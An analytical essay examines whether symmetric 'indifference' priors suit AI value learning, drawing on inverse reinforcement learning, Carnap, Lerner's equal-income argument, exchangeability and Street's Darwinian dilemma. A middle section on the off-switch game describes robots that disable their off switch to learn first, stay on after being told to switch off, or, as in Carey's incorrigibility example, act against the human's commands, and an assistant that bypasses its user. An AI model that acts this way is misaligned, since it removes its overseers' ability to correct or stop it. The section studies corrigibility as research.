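The new prior is a convenient tool because, once the system has observed the expert, the average reward function is simple in the states the expert visited. Up to rescaling, it is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for every other action. Lazzati and Metelli tested the prior on a ten-by-ten grid where the arrow actions worked in reverse in the new environment. The system's policy tended to repeat the expert's actions in the states the expert had visited.

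They prove with another example that the evenness may not carry over to a new environment. The first of two rooms has two actions, with rewards x and y. The second has one action, with reward z. Every action leaves the expert in the same room, so the only choice is between x and y, and their prior makes each equally likely to be larger. In the new environment, the action with reward y leads to the second room, so a very patient agent has to compare x with z.

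Lazzati and Metelli prove that the two policies now have unequal probabilities. If the rewards of chosen actions range from −1 to 1 and the losses from 0 to 1, staying for x is best with probability 19/48, or about 40%. The probability is below 1/2 because the expert might have rejected the action with reward x, in which case the prior subtracts a loss from x. The expert can't reject the second room's only action, so the prior never subtracts a loss from z. The flat prior on the hypercube would have given 1/2 in both environments.

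They also find a condition that makes the hypercube even. If the actions' destinations are drawn at random, with all possibilities equally likely, then every policy that fixes one action per state has the same probability on average, because for any environment and any two such policies, there is an equally likely environment in which their probabilities are swapped. But a system with so little information about where its actions lead can't plan, just as a system that saw only tokens couldn't help the user.

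If experts sometimes choose worse actions, their possible policies form a continuum, which raises a further difficulty. Lazzati and Metelli's versions of their prior for such experts give every policy in a wide range an equal volume of reward functions. Consider one state with two actions, where the expert takes the first with probability q. Their even spread over rewards implies a density for q proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)), the same form that Jaynes derived for the chemist. If q must lie between 0.01 and 0.99, this density gives a probability of about 4% that q lies between 0.45 and 0.55, while an even spread over q itself gives about 10%. Both could pass for equal treatment of policies, so Bertrand's problem arises here too.

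### Is one description privileged?

A defender of indifference could say that these examples mix sensible descriptions with silly ones. Nobody who wanted to help the user would list eight directions for a pebble. If there is a right list of outcomes, the defender can assign equal probability to each outcome on it, and the other lists don't count against indifference.

The decision at hand might determine which outcomes to count. When the system has to choose between getting the user $100 and moving the pebble north, the other seven directions aren't options. If all rankings of a long list of outcomes are equally probable, so are all rankings of any shorter list taken from it. The system's probabilities therefore stay consistent from one decision to the next, as long as each option is a single outcome.

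Real options are seldom single outcomes. "Call the doctor" might lead to a recovery by Tuesday, a recovery by Friday or a wasted afternoon. One decision may treat the child's recovery as a single outcome, while the next may have to split it because two drugs have different side effects. No prior that gives outcomes independent, evenly spread numbers can be symmetric on both the original list of outcomes and the split one. If the system switches priors between decisions, its beliefs about the user change without any evidence about her. Lazzati and Metelli accept a different prior for each environment because they want a rule for carrying behaviour from one environment to another. A value learner that keeps its beliefs from one decision to the next can't switch priors as easily.

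If the prior depends on the menu, whoever writes the menu can also change the prior. Suppose a shop offers its own kettle in eight colours and a rival's kettle in one. With equal weights on all nine, the probability that the user's favourite is one of the shop's own kettles is 8/9. Economists call a similar difficulty in modelling consumer choice the red bus/blue bus problem, in which a model can wrongly predict that painting half the buses another colour will make some drivers switch to the bus.

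Natural kinds could also supply a privileged list. These are groupings that mark real divisions in the world, such as chemical elements or diseases, regardless of how anyone lists the options. They would explain why a pebble's moving north and its moving south belong together, and they would help rule out invented properties like "grue". But natural kinds come in levels, since an element divides into isotopes and a disease into strains, and someone would have to choose which level to count. They also don't settle every case of equally good descriptions. Wine and water may both be natural kinds, but that gives no reason to prefer either of Norton's two ratios.

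More seriously, the divisions that matter in nature often don't matter to people. A hundred dollars can be a banknote, a pile of coins or an entry in a bank's computer. These have little in common physically, but the user would count them as the same outcome. Measles and pneumonia are different diseases, but a parent wants a child to recover from either for much the same reason. A list based on medicine could split the child's recovery into dozens of outcomes and leave the pebble's movement as one. That would favour the child, but only because doctors have classified diseases more finely than anyone has classified the movements of pebbles.

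The most sensible list would separate outcomes where people's preferences differ and merge them where they don't. To write it, a designer would need to know a lot about what people care about. And even if everyone agreed that the child's recovery, the $100 and the pebble's moving were the right three outcomes, giving their rankings equal weight would still lead the system to the same wrong conclusion about the user.

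## What would a system with a symmetric prior do and learn?

The wrong conclusion about the child's recovery isn't limited to lists of three outcomes. Suppose a designer gives the system a permutation-symmetric prior over value functions on a list of any length. She can choose among many such priors, but parts of the system's behaviour are the same under all those that give each outcome's value a finite mean.

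Swapping the labels of two outcomes leaves the prior unchanged, so the child's recovery and the pebble's moving are equally likely to get any given number. Their expected values are therefore equal, and the same goes for every other outcome on the list. Call the shared value m. An act that leads to outcome i with probability p_i has the expected value

Σ_i p_i m = m

because the probabilities add up to 1. If the numbers lie evenly between 0 and 1, giving the child her medicine has an expected value of 1/2, and so does pouring it down the sink. Until evidence arrives, the system has no reason to prefer any act to any other.

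This removes one difficulty with counting outcomes. Splitting the pebble's movement into eight directions doesn't change its expected value, since the average of eight numbers that each have mean m also has mean m. But the long and short lists give the same result only because every outcome on them has the same expected value.

Tarsney's random agents do have preferences, and usually favour paths that leave more gambles open, but each agent acts on one goal drawn from the symmetric distribution. A value learner with the same distribution over its user's goals acts on the average of them all, in which they cancel out, so it has no such preferences.

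### Outcomes the user has never faced

Evidence about the user breaks the tie between the outcomes it concerns. Most outcomes will never come up in anything she does, however, so the system has to generalise. Add two outcomes to the list:

- N: the neighbour's sick child recovers.
- S: a second pebble moves a metre.

Suppose the system has watched the user make ten thousand choices, none of which involved N or S. For any candidate value function u, let u′ be u with the numbers for N and S swapped.

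1. The prior is symmetric, so P(u′) = P(u).
2. The two candidates agree about every outcome in the evidence e, so P(e | u′) = P(e | u).
3. By Bayes' rule, P(u′ | e) = P(u | e).

The posterior is therefore still symmetric between N and S, and it would remain so after another ten thousand choices of the same kind. Under it, N and S have equal expected values and, ignoring ties, the user is as likely to prefer that the second pebble move as that the neighbour's child recover.

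The system can still learn something about N. If all rankings of the five outcomes were equally likely beforehand, and the system knows that the user prefers her own child's recovery to the $100 and the $100 to the first pebble's moving, then N is equally likely to be in any of the four positions relative to those three. N ranks above the first pebble's moving with probability 3/4 and above her own child's recovery with probability 1/4, but the same probabilities hold for S.

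In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, Paul de Font-Reaulx calls the task of predicting values that people's behaviour hasn't revealed the "value generalization problem". He would hate to find a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to run away from one, so nobody could have learned this from his behaviour. The problem grows as a system becomes more capable, because it can bring about more outcomes and needs to know what people think of them.

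De Font-Reaulx's solution is to infer values from other values. Someone who wants to avoid the flu, and believes that a vaccine helps, will want the vaccine. If it lowers her risk from 10% to 4%, and staying well is worth 100 more to her than having the flu, the vaccine is worth 0.06 × 100 = 6. A system with a symmetric prior could make this inference too, if it treats vaccination as a gamble over outcomes whose values it has already learned. His formula also has a term for the value of vaccination in itself, which he assumes is zero in his example. He can predict that a stranger wouldn't want the scorpion because he is confident that the stranger values his own health. For things that people value for their own sake, such as the recovery of a neighbour's child, the system still needs either direct evidence or an asymmetric prior.

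### When nothing carries over

If the prior also makes the values of different outcomes independent, the system learns nothing about N or S from evidence about the other outcomes, because the prior is a product with one factor for each outcome and that evidence changes only the other outcomes' factors. The 3/4 above is consistent with this. Learning that moving the first pebble came last lowers the estimate of its value, which makes N more likely to beat it without changing the estimate for N.

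Carnap, in *On Inductive Logic*, examined a prior with the same defect. Suppose there are 101 things, each of which either has a property P or lacks it. A complete description specifies which things have P, so there are 2^101 complete descriptions. The prior gives them all equal weight, because before any experience there seems to be no reason to think one less probable than another. Suppose the first 100 things turn out to have P. Only two descriptions fit this evidence, one in which the last thing has P and one in which it doesn't, so the probability that the last thing has P is 1/2. It would also be 1/2 if only fifty of the hundred had P, or none. Carnap wrote that adopting this prior would amount to a principle "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations for the future".

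He preferred to give equal weight to each tally, meaning each possible number of things with P, and to divide that weight evenly among the descriptions with that tally. The probability that the last thing has P is then 101/102 if all hundred before it had P, and 1/102 if none did. The two measures differ in the same way as impartial culture and impartial anonymous culture. Both treat the individual things alike, so symmetry can't guarantee learning, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Symmetry, together with the axioms of probability and some weight on every description, ensures only that finding a thing with P never makes P less likely for the next one.

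Carnap thought only the consequences of his measure, which gives tallies equal weight, could justify choosing it. He didn't appeal to the principle of indifference, which he thought led to contradictions, and the tallies have conspicuously different logical features. The consequences are less attractive when the measure is applied to values. If the 101 things are outcomes and P is "the user likes it", a system that has seen the user like a hundred outcomes gives a probability of 101/102 to her liking the next one, whether that is the recovery or the death of her neighbour's child.

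The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, generalise the point about the flat measure. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) summarises them as showing that all learning algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible data sets. Suppose one algorithm predicts that a user who wants her own child to recover also wants the neighbour's child to recover, and another predicts the opposite. If every combination of likes and dislikes is equally probable, each algorithm is right half the time.

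Rathmanner and Hutter reject the theorems' assumption of equal weights, which makes a random jumble of data as likely as an orderly pattern. They find this absurd in a world as full of structure as ours. Every raven we have seen was black, and hardly anybody thinks the next is as likely to be white as black. Rathmanner and Hutter also acknowledge David Hume's objection that it is circular to trust past patterns because doing so has worked before. Even if we set that objection aside, the existence of structure shows only that the flat prior is wrong, and a designer still has to decide which outcomes go together.

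### A reason to ask first

A system with no opinions has one attractive feature, which is that it has a lot to gain by asking. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and let a human decide. Let U be the value to the human of the act compared with switching the robot off. A robot that decides alone can expect max(E[U], 0), because it acts only if the average is positive. A rational, fully informed human allows the act exactly when U is positive, so a robot that waits for her can expect E[max(U, 0)]. The gain from waiting is

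E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to the act being good and some to it being bad.

Under a symmetric prior, swapping the labels "the robot acts" and "the robot is off" turns U into −U without changing any probability, so E[U] = 0. Suppose the values of the two outcomes are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Either outcome alone averages 1/2, while the better of the two averages 2/3, so asking gains 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 on average.

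For a given spread of U around its average, the gain is greatest when the average is zero. We can see this by moving the range in Russell's hotel example. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds a chance that the human's answer is misleading, so that she refuses some acts she would like and approves some she wouldn't. In his example the value of the booking lies between −10 and 90, and the robot does better by booking without asking once the error rate exceeds about 1.2%. The same calculation gives very different limits for other ranges:

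| Value of booking lies evenly between | Expected value of booking alone | Expected value of asking, with no errors | Error rate above which the robot stops asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 and 50 (symmetric) | 0 | 12.5 | 50% |
| −40 and 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 and 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |

With the symmetric range, the robot defers to anyone who chooses correctly more often than a coin flip would. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same result when the robot's belief about U is bell-shaped and the human errs more often when less is at stake. In that case, if the average of U is zero, deferring is optimal however noisy the human's choices are.

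A symmetric prior might therefore answer Neth's main complaint. The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from writing down the right reward function. But once answers can mislead, whether the robot defers depends on its prior, and Neth presumes that the right prior is just as hard to write down. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) asks whether designers could use knowledge of human utility to choose priors that inherently favour deferring. A symmetric prior favours deferring without requiring that knowledge. Any other prior with E[U] = 0 would too, however, so a designer who wants a cautious system doesn't need full permutation symmetry. She would also be choosing the prior for its effects, as Carnap chose his measure, and that doesn't show that ignorance requires it.

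### Where asking fails

So much deference isn't always desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. The car should rely on its own judgment because it knows that arriving safely is good. A car with a symmetric prior doesn't know this, so it would obey the toddler as long as his choices were slightly better than chance. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), whether an agent should defer depends on its confidence in its own decision and in the human's. A symmetric prior gives the agent as little confidence as possible in its own decision, so it will defer even if it has only slightly more confidence in the human's.

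The robot also needs something sensible to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers against making it maximally uncertain, because it then can't tell which act to propose. In their simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and the loss from extra uncertainty grew with the number of acts it could choose from. A symmetric prior also leaves the robot unable to tell which act to propose. If a thousand outcomes have independent values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the best one averages about 0.999. A robot that proposes one at random, and switches itself off if the person prefers that outcome, averages 2/3.

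Asking also takes time. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a household robot that asks whether to shut down before it picks up a mug or rinses a plate. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a human and a robot share a reward function that only the human knows. A symmetric prior with independent values makes the questions especially tiresome, because the robot learns nothing about one plate from permission to rinse another if the two count as different outcomes. If each question subtracts more than 1/6 from the reward in the example above, the robot stops asking and has no preference between acting and switching itself off, even when the action is pouring away the medicine.

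The post also extends the game to a hundred rounds and gives the robot two possible acts. When the human rejects the first act and tells the robot to switch off, the robot does better by staying on and proposing the second act in the next round. Letting her also answer "wait" removes this incentive, because the robot can then take "switch off" to mean that neither act is good.

In the calculation of 1/6, the human knows what the act will do. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show what can happen when she doesn't. A user wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these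 values:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which gives an average of 1. If it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 7/4. The assistant should therefore sometimes bypass a perfectly rational user. Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer if the user knows everything it knows, but that giving her more information can make it defer less if she still doesn't know everything it knows.

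Even an informed human may not be the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with another source might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. A robot with a symmetric prior has much to gain from information about the user, and it might learn as much from her diary as from her answer. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the absence of another source as one condition for the off-switch result, along with an agent that has calibrated uncertainty about its objective and a human whose interventions are reasonably rational.

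Mistakes in the robot's model are harder to guard against. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which the true reward for an act is 2 or −50, depending on what the human wants. With probability 10%, a programming error has flipped a sign, so the robot calculates 2 or 54 instead. The faulty robot performs the act whatever the human tells it, because a safe alternative worth 1 looks worse in both cases. Carey shows that an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, and that slight changes to the game would produce the same problem from an error in the prior. A symmetric prior can't contain a mistaken opinion about which outcome is better, but a sign error in the likelihood would still make the robot read every "no" as a "yes", and it would have no prior opinion to counteract the error.

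Neth also doubts that AI agents will always want to learn. Agents can rationally avoid information that might mislead them if they give extra weight to the worst case, or if they aren't certain they will update by Bayes' rule, which is often computationally intractable to follow exactly. The choice of prior doesn't remove either reason.

### Similarity between outcomes

Designers can keep much of this caution and still let the system generalise. Levine, Koltun and Popović, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, use a prior that does this. A Gaussian process treats the rewards of all states as jointly normal, with a covariance for every pair. They describe each state by features, such as the distance to the nearest car of each type, and make the covariance larger when two states have similar features. If x_k and y_k are the values of feature k in two states,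 the correlation between the rewards is

exp(−½ Σ_k λ_k (x_k − y_k)²)

where λ_k says how much feature k matters.

Suppose every outcome has an average value of zero to the user before any evidence, and let every λ_k equal 1. Suppose also that the features place the recovery of the user's child at a distance of 0.5 from the recovery of the neighbour's child and 3 from the second pebble's moving. The value of her child's recovery then has a correlation of about 0.88 with the value of the neighbour's child's recovery and 0.01 with that of the pebble's moving. If the system learns that her child's recovery is worth 10 to her, it expects the neighbour's child's recovery to be worth 8.8 and the pebble's moving to be worth 0.1.

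All outcomes still start with the same expected value, so the system has the same reason to ask before it has any evidence. But the correlations between outcomes now differ. If every pair of outcomes had the same correlation and every outcome had the same variance, the prior would be permutation-symmetric, and learning about one recovery would raise the estimates for the other recovery and the pebble equally. If all correlations were zero, it would raise neither.

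Levine and colleagues tested their method on human demonstrations of highway driving, where the aim was to go fast but slow down near police cars. The learned reward penalised speeding near the police, which the earlier methods they tested failed to capture. They also learned rewards on one grid of coloured objects and tested them on ten others with the objects in new places. Adding colours irrelevant to the reward harmed their method less than the earlier ones.

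The algorithm estimates each λ_k from the demonstrations, so a designer doesn't have to say in advance how much the police matter, but she does have to include the distance to a police car among the features and specify that distance for each state. For human values, choosing the features raises the same problem as choosing Carnap's distances between attributes, because she has to know what the labels mean. If she doesn't know which outcome belongs at which point and gives every assignment the same probability, the prior is permutation-symmetric again. The neighbour's child's recovery and the second pebble's moving then have the same expected value, however much evidence the system has about other outcomes.

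## Where does a symmetry argument about values work?

The child's recovery and the pebble's moving couldn't swap labels because the system has information about what each one is. But a planner who has to divide money between two strangers may have the same information about both. The economist Abba Lerner based an argument on this kind of ignorance in *The Economics of Control* (1944). He wanted to divide a society's income to maximize people's total satisfaction, although nobody can measure how much satisfaction a particular person gets from an income. He concluded that equal division is the best policy. Meade (1945), in *Mr. Lerner on "The Economics of Control"*, called the proof "interesting and elegant".

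### Twelve units for two people

Suppose the planner has 12 units of income for Ann and Bob. One of them gets a utility of 2√x from x units and the other gets √x, but she has no idea which is which. Both functions have diminishing marginal utility, meaning that each extra unit adds less than the one before. If Ann gets x and Bob gets the rest, total utility is

- 2√x + √(12 − x) if Ann has the first function
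- √x + 2√(12 − x) if Bob has it

With even odds, the expected total is the average of the two:

1.5(√x + √(12 − x))

The expected total is highest at x = 6, an equal split, where it is about 7.35. If the planner gives Ann 9 units and Bob 3, the total rises to 7.73 if Ann has the first function and falls to 6.46 if Bob has it. The planner therefore risks losing 0.88 to gain 0.38 at even odds. Lerner gave the same reason in words, arguing that a blind move away from equality is as likely to help as to hurt, but the probable loss is larger than the probable gain.

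The argument works for any two utility functions with diminishing marginal utility, not only square roots. Let v be their average. The expected total is then v(x) + v(12 − x). Since v also has diminishing marginal utility, moving a unit from the larger share to the smaller one never lowers this total.

Jaynes would accept the argument for even odds. Exchanging the names "Ann" and "Bob" leaves the planner's information the same, so each of them is equally likely to have the first function. The exchange doesn't change the functions themselves, so whoever has 2√x still likes income, and likes the tenth unit less than the first. Lerner assumed these facts rather than deriving them from symmetry, and used ignorance only to set the odds of who has which function.

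The choice of scale, which was a serious problem for the value learner, also does not change the result here. If we multiply the first function by ten, v changes but still has diminishing marginal utility, so the equal split remains best. However, the scale must be tied to the function, not the person. A planner who counts Ann's utility double, whichever function she has, is no longer treating the two people alike.

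### Friedman's pleasure machines

The economist Milton Friedman reviewed Lerner's book in *Lerner on the Economics of Control* (1947). He thought the appeal to "equal ignorance" was not rigorous, and replaced it with an assumption about the population: when incomes are unequal, a person's income is statistically independent of her capacity to enjoy it. His version also assumes that

- we can compare and add different people's utilities;
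- each person's utility depends only on her own income;
- marginal utility diminishes;
- the total income doesn't depend on how it is divided.

(Lerner knew that the last assumption was false, and accepted that equality would have to compromise with incentives to produce.)

Friedman's proof sorts people into classes with identical utility functions. By independence, every class has the same average income. Within a class, moving a dollar from a richer person to a poorer one raises total utility, so incomes in each class should be equal. Since the class averages match, everyone should get the same income.

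This avoids assigning probabilities from ignorance, but the new assumption could be false, for example if people who especially enjoy money work harder to get it. The assumption is also of little use for Ann and Bob. Each is alone in a class, so requiring the classes to have equal average incomes already requires an equal split. Lerner's version covers their case because it needs only a planner who can't tell them apart.

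Friedman objected mainly to Lerner's goal of maximising total satisfaction. Borrowing an argument from Henry Simons, he supposed that somebody invents a way to measure people's capacity for satisfaction and finds a hundred Americans who are enormously more efficient "pleasure machines" than anyone else. Maximising total satisfaction would require giving each of them ten thousand times the income of the next most efficient person. Friedman asked whether Lerner would accept that. He thought Lerner's analysis tended to discredit total satisfaction as a goal, and suggested that equality was more fundamental.

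Ann and Bob's shares also change as the planner learns about them:

| Probability that Ann has 2√x | Ann's best share | Bob's best share |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 60% | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| 75% | 7.9 | 4.1 |
| 90% | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| 100% | 9.6 | 2.4 |

*Equality of What?* (Sen 1979) describes a case like the last row, in which a disabled person gets half as much utility from any income as somebody else does. A utilitarian planner gives the disabled person less income, so he is worse off both in how much income he has and in how much utility he gets from a given income. In the last row, Bob has a quarter of Ann's utility, whereas equal shares would give him half.

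The even odds described what the planner knew about Ann and Bob. They should change when she learns more, so neither example counts against them. But a value learner is supposed to find out who has which values, so a designer who wants equal treatment can't rely on the system's ignorance to preserve it.

The scales also matter once the odds are uneven. At 60%, replacing 2√x with 10√x raises Ann's best share from 6.8 to 7.9. Thistle (2007), in *Generalized Probabilistic Egalitarianism*, describes a general trade-off between how well we can compare people's utilities and how much we need to know about who has which function.

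### Sen's version and the even odds

Sen (1973), in *On Ignorance and Equal Distribution*, showed that the planner doesn't have to judge social welfare by the sum of utilities. The generalised theorem, as Stewart (2021) sets it out in *Uncertainty, Equality, Fraternity*, assumes that total income is fixed, that nobody's marginal utility increases with income, and that every way of matching utility functions to people is equally probable. Social welfare can be any function of people's utilities that rises with each of them, treats everyone alike and is concave, which allows the planner to care about inequality. Under these conditions, an equal split of income maximises expected social welfare.

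This partly answers Friedman's objection. Suppose the planner adds up the square roots of Ann's and Bob's utilities, so that gains to the worse-off person count for more. If the planner knows that Ann's utility is 2√x, the best split gives Ann about 7.4 instead of 9.6, which is still more than half.

Other economists objected to assuming even odds. I. M. D. Little wrote in 1950 that "from complete ignorance nothing but complete ignorance can follow", and J. de V. Graaff agreed. McManus, Walton and colleagues (1972), in *Distributional Equality and Aggregate Utility*, tried to give the theorem a logical foundation after Lerner and two of his critics had rejected each other's proofs. They showed, as Sen also did, that an equal split has the best worst case. The proof assumes only that any person might have any of the functions and that every function has a lower limit, so it needs no probabilities.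 Ann and Bob's total is certain to be 7.35 if they share equally, while the 9–3 split could leave it at 6.46. But a planner who looks only at the worst case will refuse almost any gamble, however good the odds.

Stewart takes an intermediate approach, in which the planner keeps the whole range of probabilities from 0 to 1 that a given person has a given utility function, rather than settling on one. He applies six decision rules designed for such ranges. Five permit an equal split, but three of those also permit some very unequal ones. In his example, two people share $100, and their utilities from x dollars are x and √x. Giving one of them $99.75 produces a total utility of either 100.25 or 10.24, depending on who has which function, whereas an equal split guarantees 57.07. The sixth rule compares only best cases, so a planner following it would choose the unequal split here.

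So Little and Graaff were partly right. Swapping Ann and Bob leaves the range from 0 to 1 unchanged, just as it leaves a probability of 1/2 unchanged. The symmetry leads to 1/2 only if the planner must have a single probability. But Little's phrase "complete ignorance" poorly describes her situation, because she knows what the two functions are and that she has the same information about both people.

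### From two people to a population

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti studied this symmetry for any number of cases. A sequence is exchangeable if its probabilities stay the same under every reordering. Bernardo (1996), in *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications*, describes this as a judgment that the labels on the individual cases are "uninformative". If x₁ is Ann's value function and x₂ is Bob's, exchangeability means that

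P(x₁ = u, x₂ = w) = P(x₁ = w, x₂ = u)

for any value functions u and w. It doesn't mean that u and w are equally probable. A system can treat Ann and Bob exactly alike and still be almost sure that each of them would choose a child's recovery over $100.

Exchangeability is also weaker than independence. *Am I Allowed a Hierarchy?* (Saunders, 2026) illustrates this with an urn of three red balls and two blue ones. If we draw three balls without replacement, red–blue–red and blue–red–red each have probability 1/5, although each draw changes the odds for the next.

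De Finetti proved that if an exchangeable sequence can go on forever, its probabilities have the form

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ p(x₁ | θ) × … × p(xₙ | θ) p(θ) dθ

Here θ describes how values are distributed in the population, and p(θ) is a prior over the possible distributions. A system that can't tell people apart should therefore treat each person as a random draw from a population it is uncertain about. This is approximately right for a large but finite population. Bernardo stresses that the theorem "never specifies the required prior distribution".

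To see how much this leaves open, let θ be the share of people who prefer a child's recovery to $100. Each of these priors treats all people alike:

| Prior over θ | Probability that Ann prefers the recovery | Probability that Bob does, if Ann does |
|---|---|---|
| θ is exactly 1/2 | 50% | 50% |
| θ is spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% |
| θ is 0 or 1, with even odds | 50% | 100% |
| θ is close to 98.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% |

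The first three also treat the recovery and the money alike, but exchangeability between people gives no reason to prefer them to the fourth. If a designer uses evidence about people to choose among them, the distribution no longer comes from symmetry.

Saunders remarks that exchangeability is an odd assumption because it becomes more justified the less we know. If the system learns that Ann has a sick child and Bob has no children, it can no longer treat them as interchangeable when it predicts how they value medicine. But some of the symmetry may survive within groups. Bernardo imagines a drug trial with several doses and with men and women from different ethnic groups. Treating all the patients as exchangeable would be unreasonable, but it is often reasonable within each combination of dose, sex and ethnic group. A value learner could likewise treat parents of sick children as exchangeable,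 unless it knew something else that distinguished them.

Saunders gives another way to keep part of the symmetry. An election expert expects the Democrats to win about 70% of the seats in California, 80% in Oregon and 90% in Washington, so she can't treat the states as exchangeable. But she can model her belief about each state as a common part plus an adjustment of 0, 10 or 20 points, based on what she knows about that state. She can then treat the states as exchangeable in the common part.

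### Details that nobody cares about

We can also swap the labels of some outcomes, as we could with the pebble's moves north and south. We can do the same with the moves of two pebbles that look alike, if the system has no information that distinguishes them except which is which.

This doesn't make the system treat the choice of pebble as unimportant. If the values of the two moves are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, asking the user which pebble to move gains 1/6 on average, the same as for the two outcomes in the off-switch game. To stop the system asking, a designer has to give both moves the same value in every candidate value function. As with the pebble's eight directions, this assumes that no one cares, which is a judgment about people's values, though an easy one. It could be wrong for a particular user, such as one whose child picked up one of the pebbles on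 their last holiday.

*Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) discusses a similar problem from John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991). Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences look like an irrational cycle. But Maurice thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering, so he counts that as a different outcome from staying at home when he could have gone to Rome. With four outcomes instead of three, the cycle disappears.

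If any detail can split an outcome in this way, no pattern of choices will count as inconsistent. Broome considers two remedies. We could count outcomes as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one of them, or we could keep them separate but require people to be indifferent between them unless the difference justifies a preference. Both remedies require a view about which preferences are rational. Mamou replies that standard decision theory assumes a description that already captures everything relevant to the agent, and does not address whether that description is right. On that view, the designer has to find out what Maurice cares about before she can decide which outcomes to merge.

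*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) applies such judgments to a robot arm that hands over a coffee mug. Nineteen numbers describe the positions and rotations of the arm, a table, a laptop and a person. When a user says "Stay away from the laptop", the language model GPT-4o marks which numbers matter for the instruction. Training then randomly changes each of the other numbers and penalises the learned reward function if its output changes. In effect, this imposes a symmetry over the details that GPT-4o marked as irrelevant. The method performed up to 15% better than earlier ways of learning rewards from language and demonstrations, and needed up to 4.7 times less data.

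Users don't always say what they care about. If a user says only "Stay away", another language model compares her demonstration with the shortest path to the same place and suggests what she was avoiding. Because the marks can also be wrong, Hwang and colleagues penalise the reward function for using numbers marked irrelevant instead of setting those numbers to zero. If the language model wrongly marks the table as irrelevant, the reward function can still learn from the demonstrations that the user wants the mug kept away from it.

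## Does indifference fare better if the target is what is truly good?

A robot that keeps a mug away from a laptop has learned what its user wants, but not whether she ought to want it. People can be wrong about what matters, and a system that had accurately learned a slave-owner's values in 1800 would have helped him keep his slaves. A designer might therefore prefer a system that tries to find out what is truly good and treats people's preferences as evidence about it.

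The value learner weights each candidate value function by the probability that it is correct. "Correct" can mean that the function describes what the user values or that it describes what she ought to value. Her choices are direct evidence of what she values, but they are evidence of what she ought to value only to the extent that people tend to value what is good.

If parents would prefer a child's recovery to $100 just as often whether or not the recovery was truly better, their preferences don't change the prior odds that it is better, however many parents we ask. Indifference then looks more fitting than before. Earlier, the labels "sick child" and "$100" couldn't be swapped, because the system knew that many parents would spend their savings on a recovery. If such facts have no bearing on what is good, they no longer rule out the swap.

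### Street's boat

Sharon Street gave the best-known argument that people's values might be unrelated to what is truly good. She argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including those we would have after reflection. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) starts from the influence of natural selection on those attitudes. People nearly everywhere think they have reason to stay alive, help their families and return favours. Creatures who thought they had reason to attack their offspring would have left few descendants. If we had evolved more like lions, males might often have felt they should kill offspring that were not their own, and the females might not have held it against them.

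Street asks realists how this influence is related to the truth about value. If they answer that it is unrelated, then letting natural selection shape our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive, but only by a "fluke of luck", which she considers extremely unlikely given the "huge universe of logically possible evaluative judgements and truths". She thinks reflection can't fix this, because we can only test our value judgements against each other, and the same forces shaped them all.

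Realists might instead say that evolution favoured people who could recognise what is truly good. Street replies that this is a scientific hypothesis with a better rival. A parent who feels that she must feed her child will tend to leave more descendants whether or not the feeling is correct, much as the reflex to pull back from a hot surface helps prevent injury. This explanation is simpler and clearer, and it better explains the particular judgements people make. Street concludes that we should give up realism.

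### How much luck would it take?

The first half of the dilemma relies on a probability. Suppose there are N possible moral systems and exactly one is true. Let q_i be the probability that evolution leads people to system i, and p_i the probability that system i is true. If the two are unrelated, the probability that people end up with the true system is

Σ_i q_i p_i

If every p_i is 1/N, the sum is 1/N whatever evolution favours, and for a large N that would be a fluke.

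But the sum can be large if the p_i are uneven. Take four views: pain is bad, pain is good, pain doesn't matter, and pain is bad except on Tuesdays. (The last is adapted from an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit.) Suppose the first has a 0.97 probability of being true and the others 0.01 each, and evolution had a 90% chance of leading people to the first. The probability that they hold the true view is then 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 87%. If the four views were equally probable, it would be 25%.

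Street can allow some moral systems to be more probable than others. Among a million systems, ours could have a thousand times the average probability and still have only a 0.1% chance of being true. But she needs the total probability of systems like ours to be small, and the number of possible systems doesn't guarantee that.

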